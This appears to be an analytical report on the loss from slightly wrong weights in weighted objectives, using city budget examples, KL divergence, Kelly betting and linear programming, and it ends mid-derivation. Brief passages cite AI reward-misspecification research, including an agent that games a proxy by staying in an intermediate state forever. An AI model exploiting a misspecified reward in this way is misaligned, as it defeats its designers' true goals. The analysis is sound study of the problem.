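# How much is lost when the weights on values are slightly wrong

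## Weighted objectives and what counts as a small error

A weighted objective ranks outcomes by scoring each one on several things that matter, multiplying each score by a weight that reflects how much it counts, and adding up the results. Governments use weighted objectives to choose between policies, and engineers use them to set goals for machine-learning systems. The weights are rarely exactly right. People guess them or infer them from past choices, then pick the outcome with the highest total. This report is about how much worse that outcome is than the one they would have picked with the right weights.

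Suppose a city council has £10 million a year to divide between clinics and parks. It cares about two things, clinic appointments and park visits. Each is an attribute, which means something that affects how good an outcome is and is measured on a scale. An attribute's weight is how much one unit of it counts in the total score. After careful thought, the council judges that one appointment is worth ten park visits, so if a thousand visits earn one point, a thousand appointments earn ten. The council has four plans to choose from.

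| Plan | Clinics / parks | Appointments (thousands) | Park visits (thousands) | True value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £9m / £1m | 90 | 300 | 1,200 |
| B | £6m / £4m | 70 | 600 | 1,300 |
| C | £3m / £7m | 40 | 800 | 1,200 |
| D | £6m / £4m, costlier contractor | 60 | 500 | 1,100 |

These plans make up the feasible set, which is all the outcomes the council can bring about. Plan D is worse than plan B on both attributes, so no sensible weights would select it. Plans A, B and C form the trade-off frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier, where the council can gain on one attribute only by giving up some of the other. Weights matter only on the frontier. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, illustrates this with university admissions. A committee can prefer an applicant with high test scores and high grades to one with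 low scores and low grades without using weights, but it needs them to judge an applicant with high scores and low grades.

The council's points rise in a straight line with appointments and visits, which makes its objective linear. More generally, the value of an outcome x under weights w is

V(x; w) = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + …

where each f turns an amount of one attribute into a score. When f flattens out, the attribute has diminishing returns: each further unit adds less than the one before. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for British officials, has the example of a crisis call centre. Going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a scale of 100, and going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Adding up scores like this is legitimate only if the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend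 on the level of a third. The handbook's practical test is to listen for people who answer a question about trade-offs with "it depends".

The council may maximise only the formula its analysts wrote down, never its considered view. That formula is a proxy, an objective that someone maximises in place of the true one. Designers of AI systems can hardly avoid proxies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, takes the true reward to be the designer's preferences over outcomes and treats these as too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

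In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use "misweighting" to describe a proxy that contains everything in the true reward but gets the relative importance wrong. In their example, the true goal for a traffic system combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down, and the proxy penalises acceleration too little. In the simplest case, from Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the true objective is αx + βy, but people maximise x + y because nobody knows α or β. Leaving out an attribute is a different error, as is getting the rate of diminishing returns wrong.

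Now the loss. Write w for the true weights and v for the mistaken ones. Let x(w) be the feasible outcome that comes top under w, and x(v) the one that comes top under v. Then

loss = V(x(w); w) − V(x(v); w)

Both terms use the true weights, so the loss does not include the proxy's score for the plan it ranks first. Suppose the analysts overrate appointments at 16 points per thousand. Under their weights, plan A scores 1,740 points and plan B scores 1,720, so the council adopts plan A. Under the true weights, plan A scores 1,200 and plan B scores 1,300, so the council loses 100 points, or about 8% of what it could have had.

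Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the same quantity for problems in which a computer predicts costs and then optimises using the predictions. Their loss is the true cost of the resulting decision minus the lowest true cost possible. If several decisions tie under the predictions, they use the one with the highest true cost. Researchers in that field also call this loss decision regret, as in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026). It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the two sets of weights lead to the same outcome.

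McClelland prefers to state the loss as a share of the best attainable value, which makes different problems easier to compare. In one of his examples, the frontier is a quarter circle running from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best point is (0.95, 0.32), worth 0.79. Someone who weights both attributes equally picks (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71, and loses 10%. Someone who swaps the two weights picks (0.32, 0.95) and loses 40%.

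### How far the choice moves and how much it costs

A weighting error can move the chosen outcome and reduce the true value obtained. One of these effects can be large while the other is small, though they are easy to confuse.

In the city's case, plan B remains the best choice for any weight on appointments from 7 to 14 points. An analyst could set the weight 30% too low or 40% too high without any loss to the city. If the true weight were 14.9 and the analysts wrote 15.1, however, that small error would change the choice from plan B to plan A. Three million pounds would move from parks to clinics and there would be 300,000 fewer park visits, but the loss would be only 2 points out of 1,643.

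The reverse can also happen. Suppose the law fixes how 99% of a city's budget is spent, and the council must choose whether to spend the remaining 1% on a vaccination programme or a fountain. If the council follows a proxy that badly underrates health, it will choose the fountain. Only 1% of the budget is affected, but the city may lose most of the value that depended on the council's choice.

Mistaking one set of weights for another can lose much more than the reverse mistake, even though the error in the weights is the same size. A worked example in British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, compares four policy options on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10, option C beats option A by 83 to 82.5. Using the second weights when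 the first are true therefore loses 6.5 points, thirteen times the half point lost by using the first when the second are true.

Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, measured the error in the weights, the movement of the decision, and the regret. They simulated a decision-maker with hidden weights and used several methods to estimate those weights from noisy observations of its choices. In one simulation, three of the methods produced estimates close to zero, each with a total weight error of 5.50. One of the three still led to the best decisions, with a regret of zero, while the other two had a regret of about 2.75. The best decision in that problem depended only on whether each weight was positive or negative, and the estimates from the method with zero regret happened to have the right signs. Li and colleagues do not recommend those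 estimates, which they call not very meaningful.

More accurate weights don't always give better decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas show this with a choice between two roads, where the travel cost of each depends on some observable condition. They used two methods to fit a straight line to each road's costs, from 20 data points with a curved trend. One method produced lines that matched the costs closely but crossed in the wrong place, so a driver relying on them would take the wrong road over a range of conditions. The other method's lines fit the data very poorly, but they crossed in the right place, so the driver would always take the right road.

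### What a weight refers to

A weight of 10 is meaningless without units. If the city counts appointments singly instead of in thousands, the weight becomes 0.01, even though nobody's values have changed. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe weights as exchange rates. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another.

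Decision analysts usually handle different units by rescaling every attribute so that the worst available level scores 0 and the best scores 100. The weight then measures how much the whole swing from worst to best matters, and is called a swing weight. In the city's plans, appointments range from 40,000 to 90,000, a swing worth 500 points. Park visits range from 300,000 to 800,000, also worth 500 points. A council that values an appointment at ten park visits therefore has equal swing weights, 50 and 50. If appointments instead ranged from 80,000 to 90,000 and the range of park visits stayed the same, the appointment swing would shrink to 100 points and its swing weight to about 17, even though the council cared about health as much as before.

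This is why direct questions about importance are a poor way to find weights. Someone buying a family car will say that safety matters enormously. But if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, as in an example from the same British guidance, safety should get a low weight in that decision. In two experiments, Fischer (1995, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*) found that people's direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range of outcomes on offer. Questions about swings do better, according to Morton and Fasolo, though the answers still respond less to the range than the theory requires. They both regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them.

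The different methods of asking also produce systematically different weights from the same people, and splitting one criterion into two tends to raise its total weight. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two new jobs, one better for company and the other for commuting. Some 70% of those who imagined leaving a job with a short commute and little company chose one of the new jobs, compared with 33% of those who imagined leaving the opposite kind of job. People may have settled weights and report them badly, or they may have none until somebody asks, in which case there are no true weights for the rough ones to miss.

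Some philosophers go further and hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them exists. On this view, a great clinic and a great park might not be equally good even though neither is better, because a slight improvement to one would still not make it better than the other. The loss defined above has no meaning without true weights, so the theory of misweighting assumes that they exist. Neth makes a similar assumption about proxies in general, arguing that they cause trouble even if there is a correct way to make trade-offs. The assumption is weaker than it looks, since only the ratios between weights affect the choice. If the truth is merely vague, so that any exchange rate between eight and twelve park visits is acceptable, the loss can still be calculated at each end of that range.

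### Three meanings of "small"

An error in the weights can be small as an absolute difference, a percentage, or an angle. The angle is the one between the correct and the mistaken lists of weights when each list is treated as an arrow in space.

Suppose the city adds flood protection to its list, and its true swing weights are 60 for clinics, 38 for parks and 2 for flood protection.

| Mistaken weights (clinics, parks, floods) | Largest absolute error | Largest percentage error | Angle |
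|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 36, 4 | 2 points | 100% | about 2° |
| 54, 44, 2 | 6 points | 16% | about 7° |

The first mistake is smaller than the second by absolute difference and by angle, but much larger by percentage. We can't tell from the table which mistake causes the greater loss, because that depends on the feasible set.

Absolute differences and angles depend on the units, so measuring flood protection on a different scale changes both. The percentage error in each weight does not depend on the units, but doubling every weight is a 100% error by that measure, even though it has no effect on any decision. The angle is unaffected by such rescaling. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a refined version of the angle to compare reward functions for AI agents, first removing any difference that no behaviour of the agent could affect. Their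 angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order.

A small angle between the true weights and the proxy's weights does not guarantee a small loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent earns a large reward, say 20, each time it reaches a goal. To get there it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after each success it has a long wait in a neutral state before it can try again. The attributes are the shares of time the agent spends in each state, and the rewards are the weights. Suppose a designer who wants to encourage progress writes a proxy that gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. The angle between the two sets of weights is less than 6 degrees. But if the wait is long enough, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying in the intermediate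 state forever, which is the worst thing it could do under the true reward.

This error was large in percentage terms, because one weight changed sign. With a linear objective, the size of the weighting error still limits the loss, which here is between one and two points per step, modest beside a reward of 20. The loss looks catastrophic because the long wait keeps even the best policy's average close to zero.

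### First-order and second-order losses

Whichever measure one picks, it is useful to know how the loss changes as the error shrinks. A first-order loss is roughly proportional to the error, so halving the error cuts the loss by about half. A second-order loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so the same change cuts it to about a quarter. The two invented cases below start from the same point.

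| Error in the weights | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order loss (points) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Second-order loss (points) | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The first-order and second-order losses are equal at an error of 20%, but at 1% the first-order loss is twenty times the second-order loss. McClelland's quarter circle behaves like the second row. Going from equal weights to reversed weights doubles the error from 0.25 to 0.5 and quadruples the loss from 10% to 40%.

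The order of a loss describes how fast it shrinks as the error shrinks, not how big it is. A second-order loss can be ruinous if the error or the coefficient on the squared error is large. But as the error keeps shrinking, a second-order loss eventually falls below any first-order loss.

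## Why the loss is second-order when returns diminish

In the table of four plans, the city's ninety-thousandth clinic appointment counted for as much as its first, but later spending rarely adds as much value as earlier spending. Suppose instead that the council can split its £10 million between clinics and parks in any proportion, and that the value of each service rises with the logarithm of the money spent on it, so that every doubling adds the same amount of value. With the true weights of 0.6 for clinics and 0.4 for parks, the best split is £6 million for clinics and £4 million for parks.

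Starting from the best split, moving £100,000 from clinics to parks does about as much harm as cutting the total budget by £2,000. Moving the tenth £100,000 does about as much harm as cutting it by a further £37,000. The first move does little harm because, at the best split, the last pound spent on clinics does as much good as the last pound spent on parks. After £900,000 has moved, the clinics are short of money and the parks have plenty, so each further pound moved does much more harm.

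### The argument step by step

Write x for the share of the budget that goes to clinics and V(x) for the true value of that split, and picture V as a hill. At the top of the hill, where x = x*, the slope is zero. If it weren't, the council could climb higher by moving a little to one side. So when the choice moves a small distance d from the top, the value falls by about

½ k d²

where k is the curvature at the top, meaning how quickly the slope changes there. If the hill had a slope at x*, the formula would also need a term proportional to d, and that term would dominate for small moves.

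The distance d depends on the error in the weights. A proxy with slightly wrong weights is the same hill with a slight tilt. If the tilt adds a slope of t at x*, the new top lies where the hill's own curvature cancels the tilt, at a distance of about t/k. Putting t/k in place of d gives

loss ≈ t² / 2k

The tilt is proportional to the weighting error, so halving the error halves the tilt and the distance the choice moves, and quarters the loss. If the council wrongly gives clinics and parks equal weight, t is 0.417 and k is 4.17. The choice then moves by 0.1 of the budget, or £1 million, and the formula gives a loss of 0.0208, compared with an exact loss of 0.0201.

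For a given tilt, the loss is smaller when returns diminish faster, because k is in the denominator. Sharper curvature increases the loss from a move of any given distance, but it also shortens the move, and the loss depends on the square of the distance. As the curvature approaches zero, the formula gives larger and larger losses, until the hill is so straight that the formula no longer applies.

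Economists usually learn this result as the envelope theorem. Let h(w) be the best value attainable under weights w. If the weight on clinics rises slightly, h changes partly because the existing plan now scores differently and partly because the council can switch to a better plan. By the envelope theorem, the gain from switching is negligible to first order, so the rate of change of h is the existing plan's score on clinics. A council that keeps slightly wrong weights misses only the gain from switching, so its loss is also negligible to first order. Older proofs relied on a well-behaved set of options, but Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that the formula for h's rate of change holds for any set of options, wherever h has a derivative.

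The same argument applies to errors in things other than weights. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes a method in which engineers estimate how a system responds to its controls, then design the best controller as if the estimate were exact. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the paper proves that the extra cost scales with the square of the estimation error. Earlier work on a different algorithm had guaranteed only an extra cost proportional to the error.

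### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the value function is smooth, that it curves downward everywhere (strict concavity), and that its maximum is not at the edge of the range of options (an interior optimum). Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

Total value is not a smooth function of spending if, for example, clinics are worth a great deal up to some target and much less beyond it. It may then have a sharp peak at the target, where any move away loses a first-order amount of value. But a small error in the weights usually causes no loss, because the target remains the best choice when the weights change slightly.

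When the optimum is at the edge of the possible choices, the loss from an error can be just as small. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (Harremoës, 2017) gives the example of an investor who divides money between two assets. In each period, one doubles and the other halves. If the chance that the second asset doubles is at most one in five, the fastest-growing portfolio puts everything into the first. An investor who puts that chance at 5% when it is really 15% loses nothing, because the best portfolio is the same in both cases.

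Strict concavity matters much more, because if the top of the hill is a straight, level ridge, the slightest tilt sends the choice from one end to the other. Even a strictly concave hill can be too flat at the top. Suppose value falls with the fourth power of the distance from the best point, so that the curvature there is zero. A small tilt then moves the choice a long way, and the loss is proportional to the error raised to the power 4/3. Halving the error cuts the loss to about 40% of its original size, compared with 25% for a second-order loss. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from records of past decisions, gives the same 4/3 exponent for penalties whose curvature vanishes. A second-order loss is guaranteed only if the curvature stays above some positive minimum.

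The loss is at most the sum, over all attributes, of the error in each weight times the difference in that attribute's score between the right plan and the chosen plan. When returns diminish, a small error in the weights changes the scores only slightly, so each term in the sum is a product of two small numbers. If a small error makes the choice jump to a very different plan, the score differences can be large, and the bound shrinks only in proportion to the error.

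### A logarithmic budget worked in full

The logarithmic budget is worth working through because every step has an exact answer. There are any number of attributes, with true weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The council chooses shares x₁, x₂ and so on, which also add up to 1, to maximise

w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

A little extra money for attribute i adds value at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ. At the best split, this rate must be the same for every attribute, since otherwise the council could gain by moving money from an attribute with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. The shares are therefore proportional to the weights, and because the shares and the weights each add up to 1, each share equals its weight. An attribute with a weight of 0.6 gets 60% of the money.

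A council with mistaken weights v spends vᵢ on each attribute instead. Subtracting the true value of that split from the true value of the best one gives

loss = w₁ log(w₁/v₁) + w₂ log(w₂/v₂) + …

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and use it to measure how badly one list of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two lists match and positive otherwise.

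Multiplying the whole budget by c adds log c to the total value, however the budget is split, so a loss of L is as bad as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−L) of the budget. This fraction is close to L when L is small.

| Weights used (clinics, parks) | Split | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | £5m / £5m | 0.0201 | £199,000 (2.0%) |
| 0.55, 0.45 | £5.5m / £4.5m | 0.0051 | £51,000 (0.5%) |
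| 0.575, 0.425 | £5.75m / £4.25m | 0.0013 | £13,000 (0.1%) |

Each row halves the error in the row above and cuts the loss to about a quarter.

For small errors, a simpler formula is accurate enough. Write eᵢ for the error vᵢ − wᵢ. Expanding the logarithm gives, for each attribute, a term −eᵢ and a term ½eᵢ²/wᵢ, with further terms too small to matter. The errors add up to zero, because both lists of weights add up to 1, so the first-order terms cancel and

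loss ≈ ½ (e₁²/w₁ + e₂²/w₂ + …)

As a share of the budget, the loss is about half the average squared percentage error in the weights, counting each attribute in proportion to its true weight. If every weight is off by 10%, the loss is about 0.5% of the budget, and if every weight is off by 20%, it is about 2%.

Angle and percentage ranked the two mistakes in opposite orders, but with logarithmic values the losses are almost the same. On a £10 million budget, doubling the small weight on floods loses the equivalent of £67,000, and shifting six points from clinics to parks loses the equivalent of £75,000.

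The largest error alone is also enough to bound the loss. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) use the standard result that the KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest error in the logarithm of any weight. If every weight is within about 10% of its correct value, the loss is at most about half a percent of the budget, however many attributes there are.

### The same formula in betting and in training language models

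John Kelly derived this formula in 1956 while studying gamblers. A bettor spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes of a race and reinvests the winnings in the next one. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the bettor puts on each outcome a share equal to its probability, just as the council gives each attribute a share equal to its weight. A bettor with the wrong probabilities loses growth equal to the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the believed ones. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, restate Kelly's result as a contest with the bookmaker, whose odds also imply probabilities. The bettor's wealth grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the true ones than the bookmaker's are.

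Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even money on both sides. Here is what £100 becomes after 100 tosses with exactly 60 heads.

| Believed chance of heads | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 50% | £100 |
| 55% | £450 |
| 60% (correct) | £749 |
| 70% | £78 |
| 80% | 2p |

The bettor who believes 50% agrees with the bookmaker and gains nothing. The bettor who believes 70% is equally far from the truth in the other direction and loses money, because overrating heads reduces growth by slightly more than the most the bettor could have gained. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) also warns that investors who use Kelly betting and overrate their returns may bet so much that their wealth shrinks.

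Bettors with wrong beliefs will not notice the error by consulting those beliefs. Sharma (2026) proves in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* that a wrong portfolio seems to outperform the best one when its owner judges both by the beliefs that led to it. If the relevant quantities do not vary at random, the apparent gain exactly equals the real loss. In the council's case, the two are nearly equal. The £5 million split scores 0.0204 higher than the correct split under the mistaken equal weights, and 0.0201 lower under the true weights.

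Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, uses a mathematically similar objective. Developers train a model to earn a high reward from a system that predicts human ratings, and subtract a penalty equal to a number β times the KL divergence of the model's behaviour from that of an earlier version. The model divides its probability among possible answers much as the council divides its money among services, and the penalty supplies the curvature that the reward alone lacks. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses the fact that the loss from any behaviour equals β times its KL divergence from the best behaviour.

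The temperature also determines which errors count as small. Liu shows that the loss is quadratic in the error once the error in the estimated value of each action falls below β. Above β, the loss is roughly proportional to the error. One step in the proof makes the change visible. A learner must choose between two actions without knowing which of them is better by an amount Δ. Adding together the losses in the two possible cases gives at least

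2β log cosh(Δ/2β)

With β set to 1, the loss is 0.0100 when Δ is 0.2 and 0.0025 when Δ is 0.1, so halving the gap quarters the loss. When the gap is large, halving it only roughly halves the loss, from 18.6 when Δ is 20 to 8.6 when Δ is 10. Liu also simulated a small decision problem at four temperatures and found both patterns, with the faster improvement appearing once there was enough data.

These losses are measured against the reward minus the penalty. If the developers care only about the reward, and use the penalty only to find good behaviour, they need a very low temperature to get close to what they want. Liu notes that this puts them back in the range where the loss shrinks slowly. A penalty makes the loss second-order only if the developers value staying close to the earlier model.

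### The gap between a curve and its tangent

The general formula for the loss does not depend on logarithms or a budget. A feasible plan's total value is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights, so its graph is a straight line as the weights change. The best value attainable under each set of weights, h, is the upper edge of the lines for all feasible plans, so it can only bend upwards.

Now consider the line for x(v), the plan that comes top under the mistaken weights v. It touches h at v, because that plan is the best one there, and it lies on or below h everywhere else. Where h is smooth, this line is its tangent at v. At the true weights w, the height of h is the value the council could have had and the height of the line is the value it gets. The loss is the vertical gap between them:

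loss = h(w) − [h(v) + h′(v) · (w − v)]

In the council's case, the split of £5 million each has a value of −0.693 for any pair of weights that add up to 1, so its line is flat. The values are negative because they are logarithms of shares, and only the differences matter. The best attainable value under the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is −0.673, so the equal split loses 0.020, the same as before.

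Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence. Harremoës shows that the same construction applies to investment, data compression, forecasting and extracting energy from heat. He also shows that the loss is a Bregman divergence exactly when h has a derivative everywhere. When several plans tie for best under the mistaken weights, he measures the loss from the least harmful one, whereas Elmachtoub and Grigas use the most harmful.

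If h is smooth, the gap between h and its tangent at v is about half the curvature of h times the square of the error when the error is small, so the loss is second-order. If h has a kink at v, the gap can grow in proportion to the error, and the loss is then first-order.

A loss can be second-order even without diminishing returns, because only the shape of h matters. On McClelland's quarter-circle frontier, the objective was linear, but the loss was still second-order because the frontier was round. *Linear Bandits on Uniformly Convex Sets* (2021) contains a general version of this result. If the boundary of the feasible set curves outward by at least some minimum amount everywhere, a gap of this kind is at most a constant times the squared error.

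### How small losses add up

Losses of half a percent can compound into a large loss when an outcome depends on many factors. Suppose the value of an outcome is the product of N factors, each proportional to its share of a budget. The best plan gives every factor an equal share. If half the shares are 10% too high and the other half 10% too low, each pair of one high and one low share multiplies the value by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. There are N/2 such pairs, so the outcome keeps 0.99^(N/2) of its best value.

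| Number of factors | Loss with 10% errors | Loss with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% |

For any fixed number of factors, N, the loss is still second-order, so cutting the errors to a tenth cuts a small loss to about a hundredth. But the coefficient on the squared error grows with N. If the number of factors quadruples, the planners have to halve their errors to keep the loss the same.

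The coin bettor's wealth is a product of this kind, because each toss multiplies what the previous tosses left. Believing the chance of winning is 55% when it is 60% costs the bettor only about 0.5% a toss, but after 100 tosses the bettor has £450 instead of £749, which is 40% less.

In other cases the product may be the wrong way to measure value. Doubling the whole budget multiplies a product of 100 factors by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Few people think that a society with twice the resources would be 10³⁰ times better off. The geometric mean (the Nth root of the product) ranks every plan in the same order but only doubles when the budget doubles. By that measure, 10% errors cause a 0.5% loss for any number of factors, the same as a 0.5% budget cut. With 100 factors, the errors reduce the product by 39%, but a 0.5% budget cut would reduce it just as much.

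### Small for the chooser, large for others

The loss is second-order only when measured by the values that the choice comes close to maximising. Suppose a neighbouring village uses the city's parks but not its clinics. If the council's weights are slightly off and £100,000 too much goes to clinics instead of parks, the council loses the equivalent of £2,000. The village loses everything that £100,000 would have done for the parks. Halving the error would cut the council's loss to a quarter, but the village's only to a half.

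George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on this difference in 1985. In their model, some firms leave their wages and prices unchanged when the money supply changes, while the others adjust perfectly. Each firm was already maximizing its profit before the change, so a firm that doesn't adjust loses only a second-order amount and has little reason to act. But total output and employment were not at a maximum, because firms had set prices and wages to maximize their own profits. When many firms fail to adjust, output and employment change by a first-order amount.

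Hassan and Mertens (2011), in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, later estimated the size of a similar effect in the stock market. In their model, households know a little about future productivity and learn more from share prices. They also make small errors of optimism or pessimism, and tend to make them at the same time. When the average household is slightly too optimistic, share prices rise. Households take the rise as a sign of good news and become more optimistic, which pushes prices up further. Prices therefore carry much less information than they could. Hassan and Mertens estimate that a household could gain only 0.13% of its lifetime consumption by avoiding its own errors, while everyone's errors together cost society the equivalent of 5.31% of consumption.

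The social cost is about forty times the private one, though the ratio depends heavily on the model. Most of the 5.31% arises because Hassan and Mertens assume that people dislike waiting to find out how the future will turn out. They also do not let households gather more information, though doing so might reduce the effect. The small private cost is more robust, since it follows from the envelope theorem.

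The same reasoning applies to any decision-maker with slightly wrong weights. But the envelope argument covers only the loss in the total defined by the true weights. Losses in a single attribute within that total, or to people whose interests the total leaves out, can be first-order.

### Large errors and weights near zero

The loss grows only approximately with the square of the error, and for logarithmic values this approximation is inaccurate in two situations. One is when the error is large. Suppose the council keeps underrating parks, whose true weight is 0.4.

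| Weight used for parks | Actual loss (share of budget) | Loss by the squared-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 28% |

Under the squared-error rule, the loss levels off because the error in the weight can never exceed 0.4, but the actual loss keeps growing as park spending approaches zero. The rule also predicts the same loss for errors in either direction. Overrating parks by 0.3 costs 17% of the budget, close to what the rule predicts, but underrating them by the same amount costs 27%.

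How soon the approximation fails depends on the shape of the value function. In Sharma's model of continuous trading, the loss in growth is exactly half the squared error, however large the error. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertainty, compares a quadratic measure of loss, which has constant curvature, with a logarithmic one, whose curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a probability. The logarithmic measure's curvature grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. For a council with two attributes, h has the same curvature as the logarithmic measure, with the weight on clinics in place of p.

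A change that looks small can also be a large error in the weights. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, an unsigned note on AI risk, points out that small changes to a set of values usually have small effects if the values have a smooth, curved form. But putting a minus sign in front of the whole specification changes only a single bit and makes the worst outcome the target. Reversing the sign changes each weight by 200%, far outside the range where the second-order argument applies.

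The other problem case is a true weight close to zero, where a small absolute error is a large percentage error. If two attributes have equal weights and the council is off by one percentage point, the loss is 0.02% of the budget. If the true weight on flood protection is 0.01 and the council uses 0.02, the same one-point error loses 0.3%. If the council uses 0.001, the loss is 1.4%, more than three times what the squared-error rule predicts. If it uses zero, the loss has no limit, because the logarithm of zero spending is minus infinity.

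That last result depends on the logarithm. If value rose with the square root of spending, a council that gave floods a weight of zero instead of 0.01 would lose only about 0.005% of the attainable value. The two cases differ in how well more of one attribute can make up for having none of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

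## Linear objectives and corner solutions

A linear objective trades attributes at a fixed rate, so enough of one can always make up for having none of another. Suppose the council also owns an old railway yard and has three options for it. The council measures housing in blocks of ten homes and green space in hectares, and gives them weights of w and 1 − w respectively.

| Option | Housing (blocks) | Green space (hectares) | Value |
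|---|---|---|---|
| A, all housing | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B, mixed | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2w |
| C, all park | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

The council can also divide the yard between options. Developing half under A and half under B gives 9 blocks and 3 hectares. The value of that split is the average of A's and B's values, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The same is true for other proportions and for splits among all three options. On a graph, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, the splits fill its edges and interior, and no split is worth more than the best corner. If two corners tie, every point on the edge between them has the same value.

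Economists call a best outcome at an extreme point of the feasible set a corner solution. Mathematicians call a problem with a linear objective and a straight-edged feasible set a linear program. With diminishing returns, by contrast, a split between two options can be better than either one alone.

### Switching weights and zero-loss bands

Option B is worth more than A when w is below 3/4, and more than C when w is above 1/3. These are the switching weights, where the best choice changes. An error causes no loss if the true weight and the weight the council uses both lie between them, whereas every error caused some loss with the logarithmic budget. For example, the council could use a weight of 0.7 when the true weight is 0.4 and still make the best choice.

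If the true weight is 0.74 but the council believes it is 0.76, the council chooses A instead of B, and the green space falls from 6 hectares to none. The true value falls only from 7.48 to 7.40, about 1%. An error this small can change the choice only when two options are nearly tied, and here two extra blocks of housing almost make up for six hectares of park.

Finding such bands is routine in linear programming. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (2024) describes the standard calculation, which gives the range over which one weight can vary while the current best solution stays best. Several simultaneous errors are harder to handle, but *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming* (2015) describes a simple, safe test called the 100-percent rule. The test measures the error in each weight as a percentage of how far that weight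 could move on its own before the best solution changed. If the percentages add up to at most 100%, the current solution is still the best one.

Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for housing and 0.4 for green space. A would catch up with B if the housing weight alone rose by 0.6, or if the green-space weight alone fell by 0.2. If the council sets the housing weight 0.3 too high and the green-space weight 0.08 too low, the errors are 50% and 40% of those amounts. They total 90%, which is less than 100%, so B is still the best choice.

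Decision analysts have a related idea, the weight stability interval, which Barberis and Ródenas (2014), in *Weight Stability Intervals*, trace to work by Mareschal in 1988. O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, give an exact way to calculate it for linear objectives and apply it to options for producing biogas. Their interval is the range of weights over which the whole ranking stays the same, so it can be narrower than the zero-loss band. In the railway yard example, A and C swap places at a weight of 1/2, although B beats both there. If the true weight is 0.6, the ranking stays the same only from 1/2 to 3/4, but B remains the best choice from 1/3 to 3/4.

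Some errors in the weights never change which plan is best, however large they are. If a council must spend exactly £10 million, adding the same amount to the value of a pound in every service raises every plan's score equally. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) shows that a decision-maker solving a linear program needs only the information about the weights that separates one potentially best plan from another, which is often much less than the full list of weights. It also proves that a decision-maker who has measured all of this information with small enough errors still makes a best decision. But if some of it is missing and the decision-maker knows nothing else about the weights, there is no limit to how large the loss can be.

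### A limit on the loss

When an error in the weights is large enough to change the choice, the ranges of the attributes limit the resulting loss. The proof has three steps. As before, w denotes the true weights and v the mistaken ones, and x(w) and x(v) are the outcomes that score highest under w and v.

The loss is the true value of x(w) minus the true value of x(v). Under the mistaken weights x(v) comes top, so V(x(v); v) − V(x(w); v) is zero or more. Adding this quantity to the loss can only make it larger. Collecting the terms for each attribute then gives

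loss ≤ (w₁ − v₁)(x₁(w) − x₁(v)) + (w₂ − v₂)(x₂(w) − x₂(v)) + …

Finally, no two feasible outcomes can differ in an attribute by more than its range R, the gap between its highest and lowest feasible levels. Therefore

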